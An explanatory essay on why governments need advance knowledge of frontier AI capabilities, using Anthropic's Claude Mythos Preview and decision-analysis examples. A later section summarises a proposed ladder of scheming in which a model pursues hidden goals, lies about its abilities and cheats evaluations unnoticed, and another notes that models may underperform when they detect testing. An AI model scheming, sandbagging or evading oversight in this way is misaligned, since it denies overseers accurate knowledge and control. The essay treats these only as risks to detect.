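# Why governments need advance knowledge of AI capabilities, for safety decisions and for ordinary planning

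## What governments can and cannot see of AI development

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest level of ability that any developer has reached. Such models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The few companies that build them are also the first to use them, often for weeks before customers, regulators or outside researchers can try them.

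Governments therefore tend to learn what a new model can do some time after its developer does. Writing dating back to about 2021 argues that they should learn sooner, both for safety and for ordinary planning. Officials deciding whether to restrict a model or warn hospitals about a new hacking ability need to know about the ability while there is still time to act. In ordinary planning, governments set retraining budgets and school curricula years ahead, firms decide whom to hire, and workers choose what to train for. All of them would choose better with some idea of what AI will soon be able to do.

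Safety decisions fall mainly to cybersecurity agencies, national security officials, regulators and the AI testing institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. Planning involves finance and labor ministries, central banks, statistical offices and education authorities, along with private firms and workers. Some bodies are involved in both. In April 2026 the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve warned the heads of large US banks about a new model from the developer Anthropic and wanted them to defend their systems, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The officials meant this as a safety warning, but it also gave banks a reason to change their security budgets.

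### From training to release

The model was Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied it, describes how the model passed through each stage of development.

Development starts with pretraining, in which the developer's computers adjust the numbers inside the model until it predicts text well across an enormous collection of documents. Staff then shape the result into an assistant that follows instructions (post-training). Along the way they save copies, called snapshots, and they also keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which shows more clearly what the model can do. Anthropic writes that early signs during training pointed to very strong general capabilities. People outside the company could not see those signs unless it shared them. Outsiders can estimate how much computing power went into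 a model, but little else. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data volume or training time of several of their largest models.

Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos to hold a 24-hour review before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before. The review checked whether the model would damage the company's own computer systems. It went well, and internal use began on February 24, 2026.

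That step is internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. The system does real work at this stage. It may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than any customer will get, such as permission to change the company's code or start new training runs.

Anthropic found in testing that Mythos could independently discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company gave the model to outside testers, including government organizations, and briefed US officials before the release. A company official told the Miami Herald that the briefings reached the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On April 7 Anthropic published its findings and offered the model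 to a limited group of partners for defensive security work. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* reported that the partners included Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase. At least one large bank therefore had access to the model while others were hearing about it.

Six weeks passed between the start of internal use and the public announcement. Some officials knew earlier because the company told them. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, but the one for February 2026, when internal use began, would not have helped because it covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, according to the nonprofit evaluator METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Even the April system card was partly the company's choice, since Anthropic had never before published one for a model it was not putting on general sale.

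More people learn about a model once it is released. According to Kwon and Casper, users report problems with a model on the market, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. None of this happens when a model is used only inside the company, and outsiders learn about it only if the company decides to share information.

A government with early access to a model learns, at best, what the developer knows, and the developer's knowledge is also incomplete. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) observes that a model's overall performance improves smoothly as developers add computing power and data, while particular abilities can improve suddenly, though it acknowledges that researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Users also keep finding new abilities after release. They discovered, for instance, that asking a model to reason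 step by step made it better at solving problems. Connecting a model to tools such as a search engine can improve its abilities further.

Some models may never reach the market. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argue that companies will have growing reasons to keep their best systems to themselves. An AI that can do the work of scarce AI researchers helps its owner build the next one faster, and selling it would help competitors do the same. This is a forecast, and revenue from customers gives companies a reason to sell. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is weak evidence for the forecast, because the company was mainly concerned about the model's hacking ability, not competitive advantage. If the forecast proves right, oversight that begins at release would miss the most capable models.

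### A technology that governments did not build

Companies in every industry know more about their products than officials do. What is unusual about AI is how little the state learns from its other roles. Buchanan and Collins, who both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, make the comparison in an article for *Foreign Affairs*. Buchanan and Collins (2025), in *The AI Grand Bargain*, point out that nuclear weapons, space travel, stealth aircraft and the internet came out of US government projects or relied heavily on public money. In cases like these the state was the owner, the funder or the main customer, and it knew a good deal about the technology for that reason alone. Modern AI has roots in publicly funded science, but private capital has paid for the expansion since. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in the AI Index, industry produced 87 and universities produced one.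 (The list is a selection by the research group Epoch AI, not a census.)

Without such a role, a government has to ask for information, buy it or compel it. Kwon and Casper compare AI with two industries where the law compels disclosure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear facilities, with live access to monitoring data. Drug companies must send their trial plans and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, long before a drug goes on sale. AI developers face much lighter duties. California and New York require them to disclose what frontier models can do but give regulators no power to stop a release, according to Just Security. Five leading companies let a federal office test models before release, under agreements that The Next Web describes as voluntary.

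Nuclear inspectors know which readings matter and drug reviewers know which disease a drug is for, but a general-purpose AI model has no fixed list of uses, so it is harder to say in advance what a company should report. Kwon and Casper also point out that a regulator cannot demand information about a system it does not know exists.

Buchanan and Collins also show why the gap matters for both safety and planning. If a single user could someday cause a catastrophe with AI, they write, the government would have to consider sweeping rules even if those rules slowed innovation. If AI took over a large share of human work, the government might have to spend heavily on retraining. They expect officials to have very little time to make such choices. Buchanan discloses that he advises Anthropic, and several other contributors to this literature have worked for AI companies. These ties are no reason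 to dismiss the argument, but readers should know that it comes from a small group of people.

### Where the argument came from

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), the fullest early statement on the subject, sets out a plan for governments to measure AI systematically. Jess Whittlestone was a researcher at Cambridge. Jack Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic and had been policy director at OpenAI, according to Clifford, who interviewed the pair for his podcast.

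Whittlestone and Clark thought companies were deploying AI faster than governments could understand it. Facial recognition and manipulated video had spread widely before officials were ready, although both had been in research for over a decade. Governments already use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads. For AI, they relied on consulting experts from time to time, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too slow and haphazard.

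They distinguished measurement, which means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which means repeating the measurement so that changes show up. They wanted governments to do both for two groups of things:

- systems already in use, including their biases, their reliability and the harm they cause
- new capabilities in research, which officials could follow through published papers, standard tests and the computing power, data and money going into the field.

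The second group was meant to give early warning. For example, a sudden rise in published work on AI for cyberattacks might prompt a government to spend more on defense. The proposal also covered planning from the start. One suggested pilot project would track the use of AI for economically important tasks, so that governments could forecast and prepare for changes in people's jobs.

Their best evidence that measurement can work came from facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project tested commercial systems from five companies and found that accuracy varied with a person's gender and skin type. IBM, one of the five, updated its system in response. A year later the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred systems and found significant differences between demographic groups. All of these tests, however, were of products already on the market.

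This points to a limit in the 2021 plan. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark say that governments would look at what is commercially available and would not seek more corporate information than an ordinary customer could get. That was reasonable when much of the leading research appeared in open papers. But a government that followed the plan strictly in March 2026 would not have found Mythos, because no customer could buy it. Developers also disclose less than they did. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* (2026), developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers' openness out of 100, fell from 58 to 40.

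Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would deploy harmful systems that officials lacked the tools to deal with. The information gap would widen, and surprised lawmakers would write hurried and imprecise laws. Private interests would then fill the gap with measurement schemes that served narrow commercial ends.

Britain, the United States, Japan and others founded AI institutes, and in Britain the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) examined which monitoring gaps the government was well placed to fill. But the last prediction has partly come true. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests cannot show how far AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside companies. The companies now hold the best data on this and choose most of what to publish. Whether commercial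 interest distorts what they publish is a separate question. METR criticized part of the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report but had no complaint about how the company presented the available evidence.

In 2023, Anderljung and 23 co-authors from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including Whittlestone, called for standards for developers, ways for regulators to see into development, and means of enforcement. They treated information as the "lifeblood" of governance, because a regulator without it may aim at the wrong target, choose a remedy that does not work or cause new harm. Unlike the 2021 proposal, theirs covered development inside companies. Waiting for a model's release could be too late, because a thief can steal it before then and staff may already be using it.

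They also thought that licensing would be premature for the models of the day and that badly designed rules could slow useful research, but that governments could start improving their view of development at once. This is probably the most persuasive part of the case, since a person can doubt that AI is dangerous and still want the facts that would settle the doubt. Reports to a government can leak, so the authors advise regulators to collect only what they clearly need and show it to few people. At least one developer now accepts the general principle. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* states that effective governance requires visibility into how frontier capabilities are evolving. It is harder to agree on what a company must hand over, and when.

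### Four kinds of information

"Information about AI" covers several different things, and a government may be well supplied with one and have almost nothing on another.

| Kind of information | What it tells a decision-maker | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Present capabilities | What a model can do now, when someone uses it competently | Test results, trials by outside experts |
| Expected capabilities | What models will probably be able to do in the coming months or years | Trends in test results, planned computing power, developers' forecasts |
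| Incidents | What has gone wrong, or nearly gone wrong | Reports from companies, users and employees |
| Economic use | Who uses AI, for which tasks and how much | Usage records, business surveys, company accounts |

*Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, from the research center GovAI, suggests that companies voluntarily report capability test results, which help officials assess a new model's likely impact, and computing needs, which indicate where development is heading. Test results are more reliable, but they may leave officials little time to act. Figures on computing power can come earlier, but they do not show which particular abilities a model will have.

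Incident reports are useful because they describe real events. The AI Index counted 362 documented incidents in 2025, up from 233. This total is hard to interpret because it can rise just because more people use AI, and it leaves out unreported accidents inside companies.

Economic use is the least connected to safety testing, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists it separately, as information governments and the public need to analyze the economy and the labor market. Use can lag far behind capability. When Anthropic announced Mythos, the model had exceptional abilities but hardly any users outside the company. A labor ministry relying only on its test results would have expected changes in the job market too soon, and a security agency would have seen no reason to worry if it had checked only usage figures.

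The earliest evidence of economic use also often comes from the developer, because its engineers and researchers are the first people to work with a new model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) therefore asks companies to report both what their internal models can do and how they use them.

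## How early information changes a decision

The safety and planning halves of the argument rest on the same reasoning. Learning something about AI helps an official only if it could lead to a different choice. In decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, this benefit is called the value of information. It is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning something before choosing.

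### Putting a value on information

Where the possible outcomes are losses, the value of information is the expected loss under the best choice made without it, minus the expected loss when the choice can follow the signal. In symbols:

V = minₐ E[L(a)] − Eₛ[ minₐ E[L(a) | s] ]

The letter a stands for an action, L(a) for the loss that follows from it, and s for the signal. E is an average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. In the first term, the decision-maker has to pick one action for all cases. In the second, they pick the best action for each signal, and the formula averages the resulting losses over the signals they might receive.

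Early information has no value if nothing it could reveal would change the decision. A finance ministry that will fund the same number of training places whatever it reads about AI gains nothing from even an accurate report. Information cannot leave someone who responds sensibly worse off, because they can ignore it, unless they paid too much to get it.

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, worked this out in a 1966 paper reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984). He was dissatisfied with the information theory that Claude Shannon had developed for communications because it considers only probabilities, while a decision-maker also needs to consider consequences. If losing all your money on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either carries the same amount of information in Shannon's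 sense.

Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract without knowing what the work would cost or how low its rivals would bid. Knowing the lowest rival bid was worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, although the range of possible bids was only twice as wide as the range of possible costs. The company could use the rival bid to make sure of winning, but could do much less with the cost. Knowing both was worth slightly more than the two values added together.

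The question officials are most unsure about is not always the most useful one to answer. Two facts may also be more useful together than separately. For example, if a bank knows that an AI model can break into its software and when the model will be released, it can schedule its repairs.

Howard also asked what the company should pay a perfect clairvoyant. No real source of information can be worth more than that. Howard wrote that real sources fall short through chance or through "incompetence or mendacity or both". A government that relies on a developer's own account of its model has to allow for all three.

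### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a new AI capability has a 10% chance of causing $200 million in harm. The government can prepare at a cost of $10 million, which would reduce the harm to $40 million if done early but only to $160 million if done late.

| Approach | Cost if no harm is coming (90%) | Cost if harm is coming (10%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and do nothing | 0 | 200 | 20 |
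| Prepare now, without information | 10 | 50 | 14 |
| Follow a perfect early warning | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| Follow a perfect late warning | 0 | 170 | 17 |
| Follow an imperfect early warning | 2 on average | 80 on average | 9.8 |

Without information, waiting costs 20 on average and preparing costs 14 (10 for certain plus a 10% chance of 40), so the government should prepare. A perfect early warning would let it prepare only when harm is coming. It would then pay 50 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, an average of 5. The warning is therefore worth 14 minus 5, or 9.

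A perfect late warning is as accurate as a perfect early one, but following it leads to an average loss of 17. A government that can prepare without a warning would do better to do so than to wait, so the late warning has no value to it. The late warning would have value only if late preparation could bring the harm below 130.

Some governments cannot prepare without a warning, perhaps because the legislature refuses to fund measures against a danger that nobody has demonstrated. Without a warning they do nothing, at a cost of 20. For them, the late warning is worth 3 and the early one is worth 15.

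Real warnings are sometimes wrong. Suppose an early warning catches 80% of the cases in which harm is coming and gives a false alarm in 20% of the cases in which it is not. Out of 1,000 such situations, harm is coming in 100. The warning catches 80 of these, misses 20, and gives 180 false alarms among the other 900. The total cost is 9,800, or 9.8 per situation: 2,600 for 260 preparations, 3,200 for 80 reduced harms and 4,000 for 20 full ones. The warning is still worth 4.2 per situation, even though 69% of the alarms are false.

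Tomasik (2007) describes a method that works out, for each possible signal, how much better the new best choice is than the old one, and weights the result by the probability of that signal. For a government that was going to prepare anyway, the gain of 4.2 comes entirely from cases with no alarm, because an alarm would not change its decision. When there is no alarm, the chance of harm falls from 10% to 2.7%, and the government can save the cost of preparing. A government that would otherwise have done nothing gains more, 10.2, all of it from alarms.

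Early preparation costs 10 and prevents 160 of harm, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 10/160, or 6.25%. A signal has value only if it can move the estimated chance of harm across this threshold.

### The same table as a planning choice

A labor ministry deciding whether to set up a retraining scheme could use the same table. The harm is now a collapse in demand for a large occupation, which has a 10% chance of happening, and the scheme costs 10. If the scheme opens before the layoffs, people can retrain while they are still earning, and the loss falls to 40. If it opens afterwards, many have already spent their savings or taken worse jobs, and the loss falls only to 160.

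Employment figures that arrive too late to change a decision are of no use to a ministry that can act without them, even if the figures are accurate. They tend to arrive too late because they record jobs that have already gone.

The evidence available to planners is also hard to interpret. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites relative employment declines of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but also Danish data showing almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in a few occupations, such as writing. A ministry could reasonably read these findings as a warning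 or as no sign of a problem.

Governments usually have more time for ordinary planning than for safety decisions. The United Nations panel describes a chain that runs from the technology to access, adoption, diffusion and economic outcomes. Firms have to train staff, organize their data and change how they work before AI affects many jobs. A hacking ability, by contrast, can do damage as soon as a malicious person has access to the model.

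False alarms in security and in planning also affect different people. The public budget covers most of the cost when a security agency prepares for an attack that never comes, but some of the burden of a wrong planning forecast falls on workers who spent a year training for a new job when they could have stayed in their old one. A ministry can limit this harm by starting with a small scheme and expanding it later, an option not included in the table.

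### How much warning is enough

Whether a warning counts as early depends on what the recipient has to do with it. Lead time is the time between learning that a capability exists or is coming and its effects reaching the outside world. For the warning to be fully useful:

lead time > time to verify + time to decide + time to carry out

A government that can install a software fix in a week will still be late if it first spends two months checking the warning and another month deciding who is responsible. The six weeks between Anthropic's first internal use of Claude Mythos Preview and its public announcement might be enough to repair some critical systems, but not to pass a law or open a training college.

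AI also keeps improving while officials respond. One measure of AI ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months.

Suppose a government needs one month to verify a warning, three to decide and eight to carry out its decision. At that rate of growth, the time horizon increases about tenfold over those twelve months. It increases about 20% over 30 days, the longest a US framework gives officials to examine a model before release. A response within 30 days would therefore apply to roughly the technology that officials examined, while one that takes a year has to be designed for models that do not yet exist.

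A tenfold rise in this measure does not mean ten times the harm or ten times as many jobs affected. The real pace may also be slower. The United Nations panel cites a study that put the doubling time at four to seven months, which would mean a three- to eightfold rise in a year. Even at the slower rate, a plan based only on today's models would be out of date by the time it took effect.

Evidence goes out of date in the same way. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025. By October its leaders were publishing an interim update, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a yearly report could not keep up. The 2026 edition, published in February, drew on evidence from before December 2025. An official who consulted it in autumn 2026 was relying on research at least nine months old.

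A government can meet the lead-time condition by learning of a capability sooner or by responding faster. It can shorten verification by arranging access and hiring testers before it needs them. It can shorten the decision by setting a trigger, meaning a capability level or event that obliges someone to act. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that companies and governments were developing early warning systems of this kind, some of which call for specific safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears. With a trigger, officials debate the response in advance, when they are under less pressure.

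### Two dilemmas about acting early

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in Britain, described the tension between acting early and knowing enough, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can easily change its course, but nobody can foresee the effects well enough to know what to change. Once the technology is in wide use, the effects are plain, but people and businesses depend on it, so change is slow and expensive.

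In the worked example, likewise, preparation prevents 160 of harm while the government is still unsure, but only 40 once everyone can see what is coming.

Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem for AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and difficult to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

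The two dilemmas are similar, but Collingridge was mainly concerned with losing control of a technology as it becomes established. The evidence dilemma also covers harm that happens during the wait and the risk of early action itself. On that view, the cost of 10 in the example may be too low, because a government that adopts a poor rule often keeps it for years.

The United Nations panel restated the dilemma in July 2026 and judged it "serious but not insurmountable". It pointed to harder tests that are closer to real work, methods for looking inside models, and continued measurement after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also starts from the dilemma. It presents gathering evidence as a complement to other policies, including some that do not regulate AI directly. One example is encouraging insurance, which gives companies a financial reason to protect public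 safety.

Early information helps much more with the first half of Collingridge's dilemma than with the second. If a government learns of a danger but has no legal power, money or staff to respond, it cannot change what it does, so the information is worth nothing to it. According to the United Nations panel, most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in AI. To benefit from better warnings, these governments would also need better means of using them.

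### Can precaution replace information?

If preparing blind is the right choice in the example, a government could fairly ask why it should go to the trouble of getting information at all. When precautions are cheap, it has little reason to. If preparation cost 1 instead of 10, preparing blind would cost 5 on average, and even a perfect early warning would reduce that by only 0.9.

Some developers have already taken precautions without proof that their models were dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

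The objection is weaker for expensive measures. In the example, a perfect early warning is worth the most, 14.4, when preparation costs 16 and preparing blind is as good as waiting. Blind precaution also assumes that the government knows what to prepare for. If there is an even chance that it picks a measure that does nothing to reduce the harm, preparing blind costs 22 on average, which is worse than waiting. Knowing what the danger is, and not only whether it is coming, would make preparation worthwhile again.

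There is also a political risk, because a government can keep asking for more information to avoid ever acting. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect certain risks. They point to debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for better evidence helped to delay regulation and protect industry. They still want governments to use evidence, and argue that the first aim of regulation should be to find and study the risks. They set out 15 goals for doing so. Their warning about delay fits the example, in which a government that insists on late proof pays 17 when it could have paid 14.

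Attitudes to risk also complicate the comparison. The table treats a 10% chance of losing 200 as equivalent to a certain loss of 20, and many people would disagree when the loss is a catastrophe. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, a study in decision analysis, cites earlier work showing that people who are more averse to risk do not always value warnings more.

Greater potential harm can also make a warning less valuable. If the government in the example counts the full harm as 400, twice as much as before, the expected loss from preparing without the warning is still 14. The expected loss from following the imperfect warning rises to 13.8, because missed cases now count for more, so the value of the warning falls from 4.2 to 0.2. An unreliable warning is therefore a poor reason to give up a precaution against the worst harms.

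### False alarms

The imperfect warning in the example stays useful even with many false alarms. If it still catches 80% of real cases, it becomes worthless only when it also goes off in two-thirds of the cases where nothing is coming. At that point, the absence of a warning is so rare, and such weak evidence of safety, that the government may as well prepare every time.

This assumes that officials respond to warnings as readily after many false alarms as they did at first, which is doubtful. If false alarms lead them to ignore half of the warnings, the expected cost rises from 9.8 to 14.9, which is more than the cost of preparing without any warning. A warning system can therefore leave a government worse off if officials rely on it instead of taking precautions and then ignore some of its warnings.

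Tests can overstate or understate what an AI model can do. The United Nations panel notes that a model may have memorized the published answers to a test, which makes it look more capable than it is. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and perform below its ability, so that testers miss something dangerous. Bengio and colleagues add that pre-release tests often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. A security agency should worry most about errors that hide a danger.

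A second, more careful test would remove some false alarms, but it makes verification take longer and may use up the lead time. It is often better to match the response to the strength of the evidence. When the evidence is weak, officials can alert a few specialists or order further tests. They can keep expensive or disruptive measures for confirmed warnings. Limited first steps also do less damage to trust if the alarm turns out to be false.

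### Forecasts that are too poor to use

Forecasts of AI progress have a mixed record. According to the United Nations panel, several AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad significantly earlier than many experts had predicted. Bengio and colleagues thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically, a forecast so broad that a skeptic could call it useless.

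Even a forecast that sounds fairly accurate can be too poor to use. In the example, if a forecast gives false alarms in 20% of harmless cases, it has to catch more than 52% of harmful ones to be of any use to a government that can prepare without a forecast.

Much of the information at issue concerns models that already exist, rather than forecasts of future ones. Anthropic's staff could test what Mythos was able to do while outsiders were still guessing. They could have shared those results without predicting the future of AI. Test results have their own errors, but disagreement about what AI will be like in 2030 is no reason to withhold them.

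A forecast only has to be precise enough to show correctly whether the chance of harm is above or below the break-even point. A ministry deciding whether to fund a small pilot scheme, for example, needs to know whether large job losses are reasonably likely within the next few years, but not exactly when they would happen.

The objection is strongest for decisions with long lead times, such as what to teach children who will start work in ten years. Today's test results are little help in predicting the jobs those children will find, and schools cannot wait to find out.

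## Safety decisions that depend on early warning

Some government responses to a dangerous AI capability take days, but others take so long that officials have to start on them before the capability exists.

| Decision | What takes the time | Rough notice needed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit a model's release | Checking the evidence and settling who has the power to act | Days to weeks |
| Repair critical software | Finding flaws, writing fixes and getting every operator to install them | Weeks to months |
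| Demand stronger protection for a model | Securing the developer's computers before a thief can copy the model | Months |
| Change security standards | Agreeing on new methods and replacing the old ones in every device | Usually years |
| Negotiate with other states | Building trust and working out how each side can check on the other | Years |
| Slow down development | Finding and monitoring the chips that developers use | Years to prepare, less to carry out |

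These are rough estimates, and urgent work can take less time. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI moved up a planned change to their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. Limiting a release can be quick because the company only has to switch off a service. Anthropic did this in June 2026 when, according to Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make it withdraw two models. This works only while the company controls the model. If someone publishes or steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the developer can't recall the copies, even if ordered to.

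Some of these decisions also depend on earlier ones. A government that has never tracked AI chips cannot slow development at a few months' notice, because it does not know where the work is happening.

### Deciding in advance what counts as a warning

A trigger is a level or event that obliges someone to act. To set one, a company or government has to decide which ability it is worried about, how to test for it, what result counts, and who must then do what by when. For example, a developer might agree to tell a cybersecurity agency within 24 hours if a model, working alone, breaks into a fully updated web browser in at least one of ten attempts. People can argue about each of these numbers before anyone has a model to sell or an attack to stop.

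If a trigger leaves out one of these parts, the company can decide it later. In its 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more than the company's second level of protection. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, pointed out that it was unclear when Anthropic would do this. They found similar gaps in other voluntary schemes, such as promises to report "dangerous capabilities" that did not specify which ones. Companies also set different thresholds, so one developer might report an ability that another would not.

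The developer also has to repeat the test, because a model that falls short of the trigger's capability level in March may reach it in June if someone has connected it to better tools.

### Early signs of a dangerous capability

Most triggers concern the dangerous ability itself. Pistillo and Stix wanted developers to report much earlier, when a model acquires what they call a precursory capability, a simpler skill that the dangerous one requires. They compare this to a thief who must be able to pick locks to empty a vault. Picking locks requires skill with tools, which requires being able to hold the tools and see or feel the vault.

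Under the proposed "zoning taxonomy", experts would break each dangerous capability down into precursory skills and arrange them in zones leading up to a red line, where the risk is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. The zones would also set the timing of disclosure, with a developer reporting a precursory skill as soon as its own tests found it, before releasing the model.

Pistillo and Stix illustrate this with scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with what its developers intended. In the first zone, the model can reason about itself and achieve goals. Next, it can work out that people have power over it, and later that they may stop it if they discover its aims. It can then pursue goals in secret and lie about its abilities, first under weak oversight and then under strong oversight. At the red line, it can cheat on evaluations without anyone noticing.

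Scheming shows why detecting early signs of a capability is more useful than detecting the full capability. A model that can cheat on evaluations unnoticed can also pass a test for scheming, so developers have to catch the problem while the model is still bad at hiding it. Hacking ability is easier to see, but governments need to learn of it early enough to finish securing hospitals' computer systems before a model can break into them.

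Early signs are also less informative because harmless models can show them. If a dangerous capability requires a certain skill, a model without that skill can't have the capability, but having the skill is only weak evidence of it. Every useful AI assistant, for example, can achieve goals. Reports from the first zones would therefore be frequent and mostly about harmless models, and only the later zones, which fewer harmless models would reach, could justify costly measures.

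Pistillo and Stix propose that governments' AI safety institutes should receive the reports, because the institutes have technical staff and do not compete with the companies. Other researchers had worried that sharing test results could set off a race between developers, but a neutral recipient can keep the results confidential. The institutes would protect the information more tightly as a capability approached the red line, classifying it if necessary, and would share it with institutes in other countries that could keep it secure.

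The scheme depends on knowing the route to a dangerous capability. Pistillo and Stix borrowed the idea from nuclear safety, where engineers trace how one failure leads to another in a plant that people designed and understand. Nobody understands an AI model that well, and it might reach a dangerous ability by a different route than a human would. A new model could also pass through several zones between rounds of tests. Some companies have tried to deal with this by acting on forecasts. For instance, Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research covers expected speed-ups as well as observed ones.

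### Before AI can automate AI research

A late warning about a hacking tool leads to more damage. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) argues that a late warning about AI that can automate AI research may be useless, because by then governments could have lost the ability to restrain the technology. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group known for its warnings about advanced AI.

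Under one plan for restraining AI development, governments would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, and check that other countries did the same. Training is the right stage to control because it is hard to hide. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips to train but only a few to run.

The weak point of the plan is that research keeps reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year according to the estimates Barnett cites. If two countries took two years to agree on a limit, the right limit would have fallen by a factor of at least 9, and possibly 3,600, during the talks. Governments that wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months would therefore have to restrict some research too. They might manage this at present, because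 relatively few people can advance the state of the art, and officials could track them and interview them about their work.

An AI that could do the research itself would remove this advantage. It could run on a small group of chips that no inspector was watching. Deleting the AI would not reassure other countries, because ordinary training leaves many copies of a model on different machines and nobody knows how to prove that all of them are gone. Barnett adds that companies have strong reasons to build such a system and that its danger is less obvious than that of, say, a model that can design weapons. Governments would therefore need to know it was coming before a company trained it.

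Barnett wants mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and protection for employees who speak out. He also suggests that the United States and China exchange information on their data centers and the progress of their internal models. Each side would then know how close the other was, which would help prepare for an agreement.

He concedes, however, that nobody can predict what abilities a model will have after training, or reliably measure whether it could set off dangerous progress on its own. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, often miss abilities that matter, so it is difficult to translate a score into a level of risk and even harder to set a red line. Governments may recognize the point of no return only after passing it, so he advises them to act early.

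This is a serious problem for the proposal that governments track capabilities to know when to act. If tests cannot show when that time has come, better reporting will not either. The concession weakens the case for basing drastic measures on a test score, but it strengthens the case for preparations that do not depend on getting the date right, such as tracking where chips are. Barnett thinks these would cost relatively little, though small companies might disagree because he also suggests limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and steering them towards renting computing power.

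The argument also assumes that automated research would produce dangerous models quickly. If advances continued to depend on large experiments, an automated researcher running on a few chips could make little progress, and governments would have longer to respond than Barnett fears.

### Claude Mythos Preview, February to June 2026

Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, and announced it publicly on April 7. US officials learned privately of its hacking ability between those dates. The announcement also launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organizations use the model to secure their own software. On June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

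Fifteen weeks passed between the model's first wide use inside Anthropic and the public sale of a comparable one. The partners in Project Glasswing had the last nine of those weeks to look for flaws with a tool that ordinary attackers could not buy. That is enough time to fix much software, but not to replace old equipment that no longer receives updates.

How much this was worth depends on how much better Mythos was than the models attackers already had. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The jump in exploitation suggests that officials who relied on the trend would have expected this level of skill around November, planned their repairs for the autumn, and been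 unprepared in the spring.

The second finding affects what defenders should have done with the time. If Mythos was mainly better at turning known flaws into working attacks, the most urgent job was to install existing fixes, which banks and hospitals could do without access to the model. If it was also much better at finding new flaws, the partners had an advantage nobody else could match.

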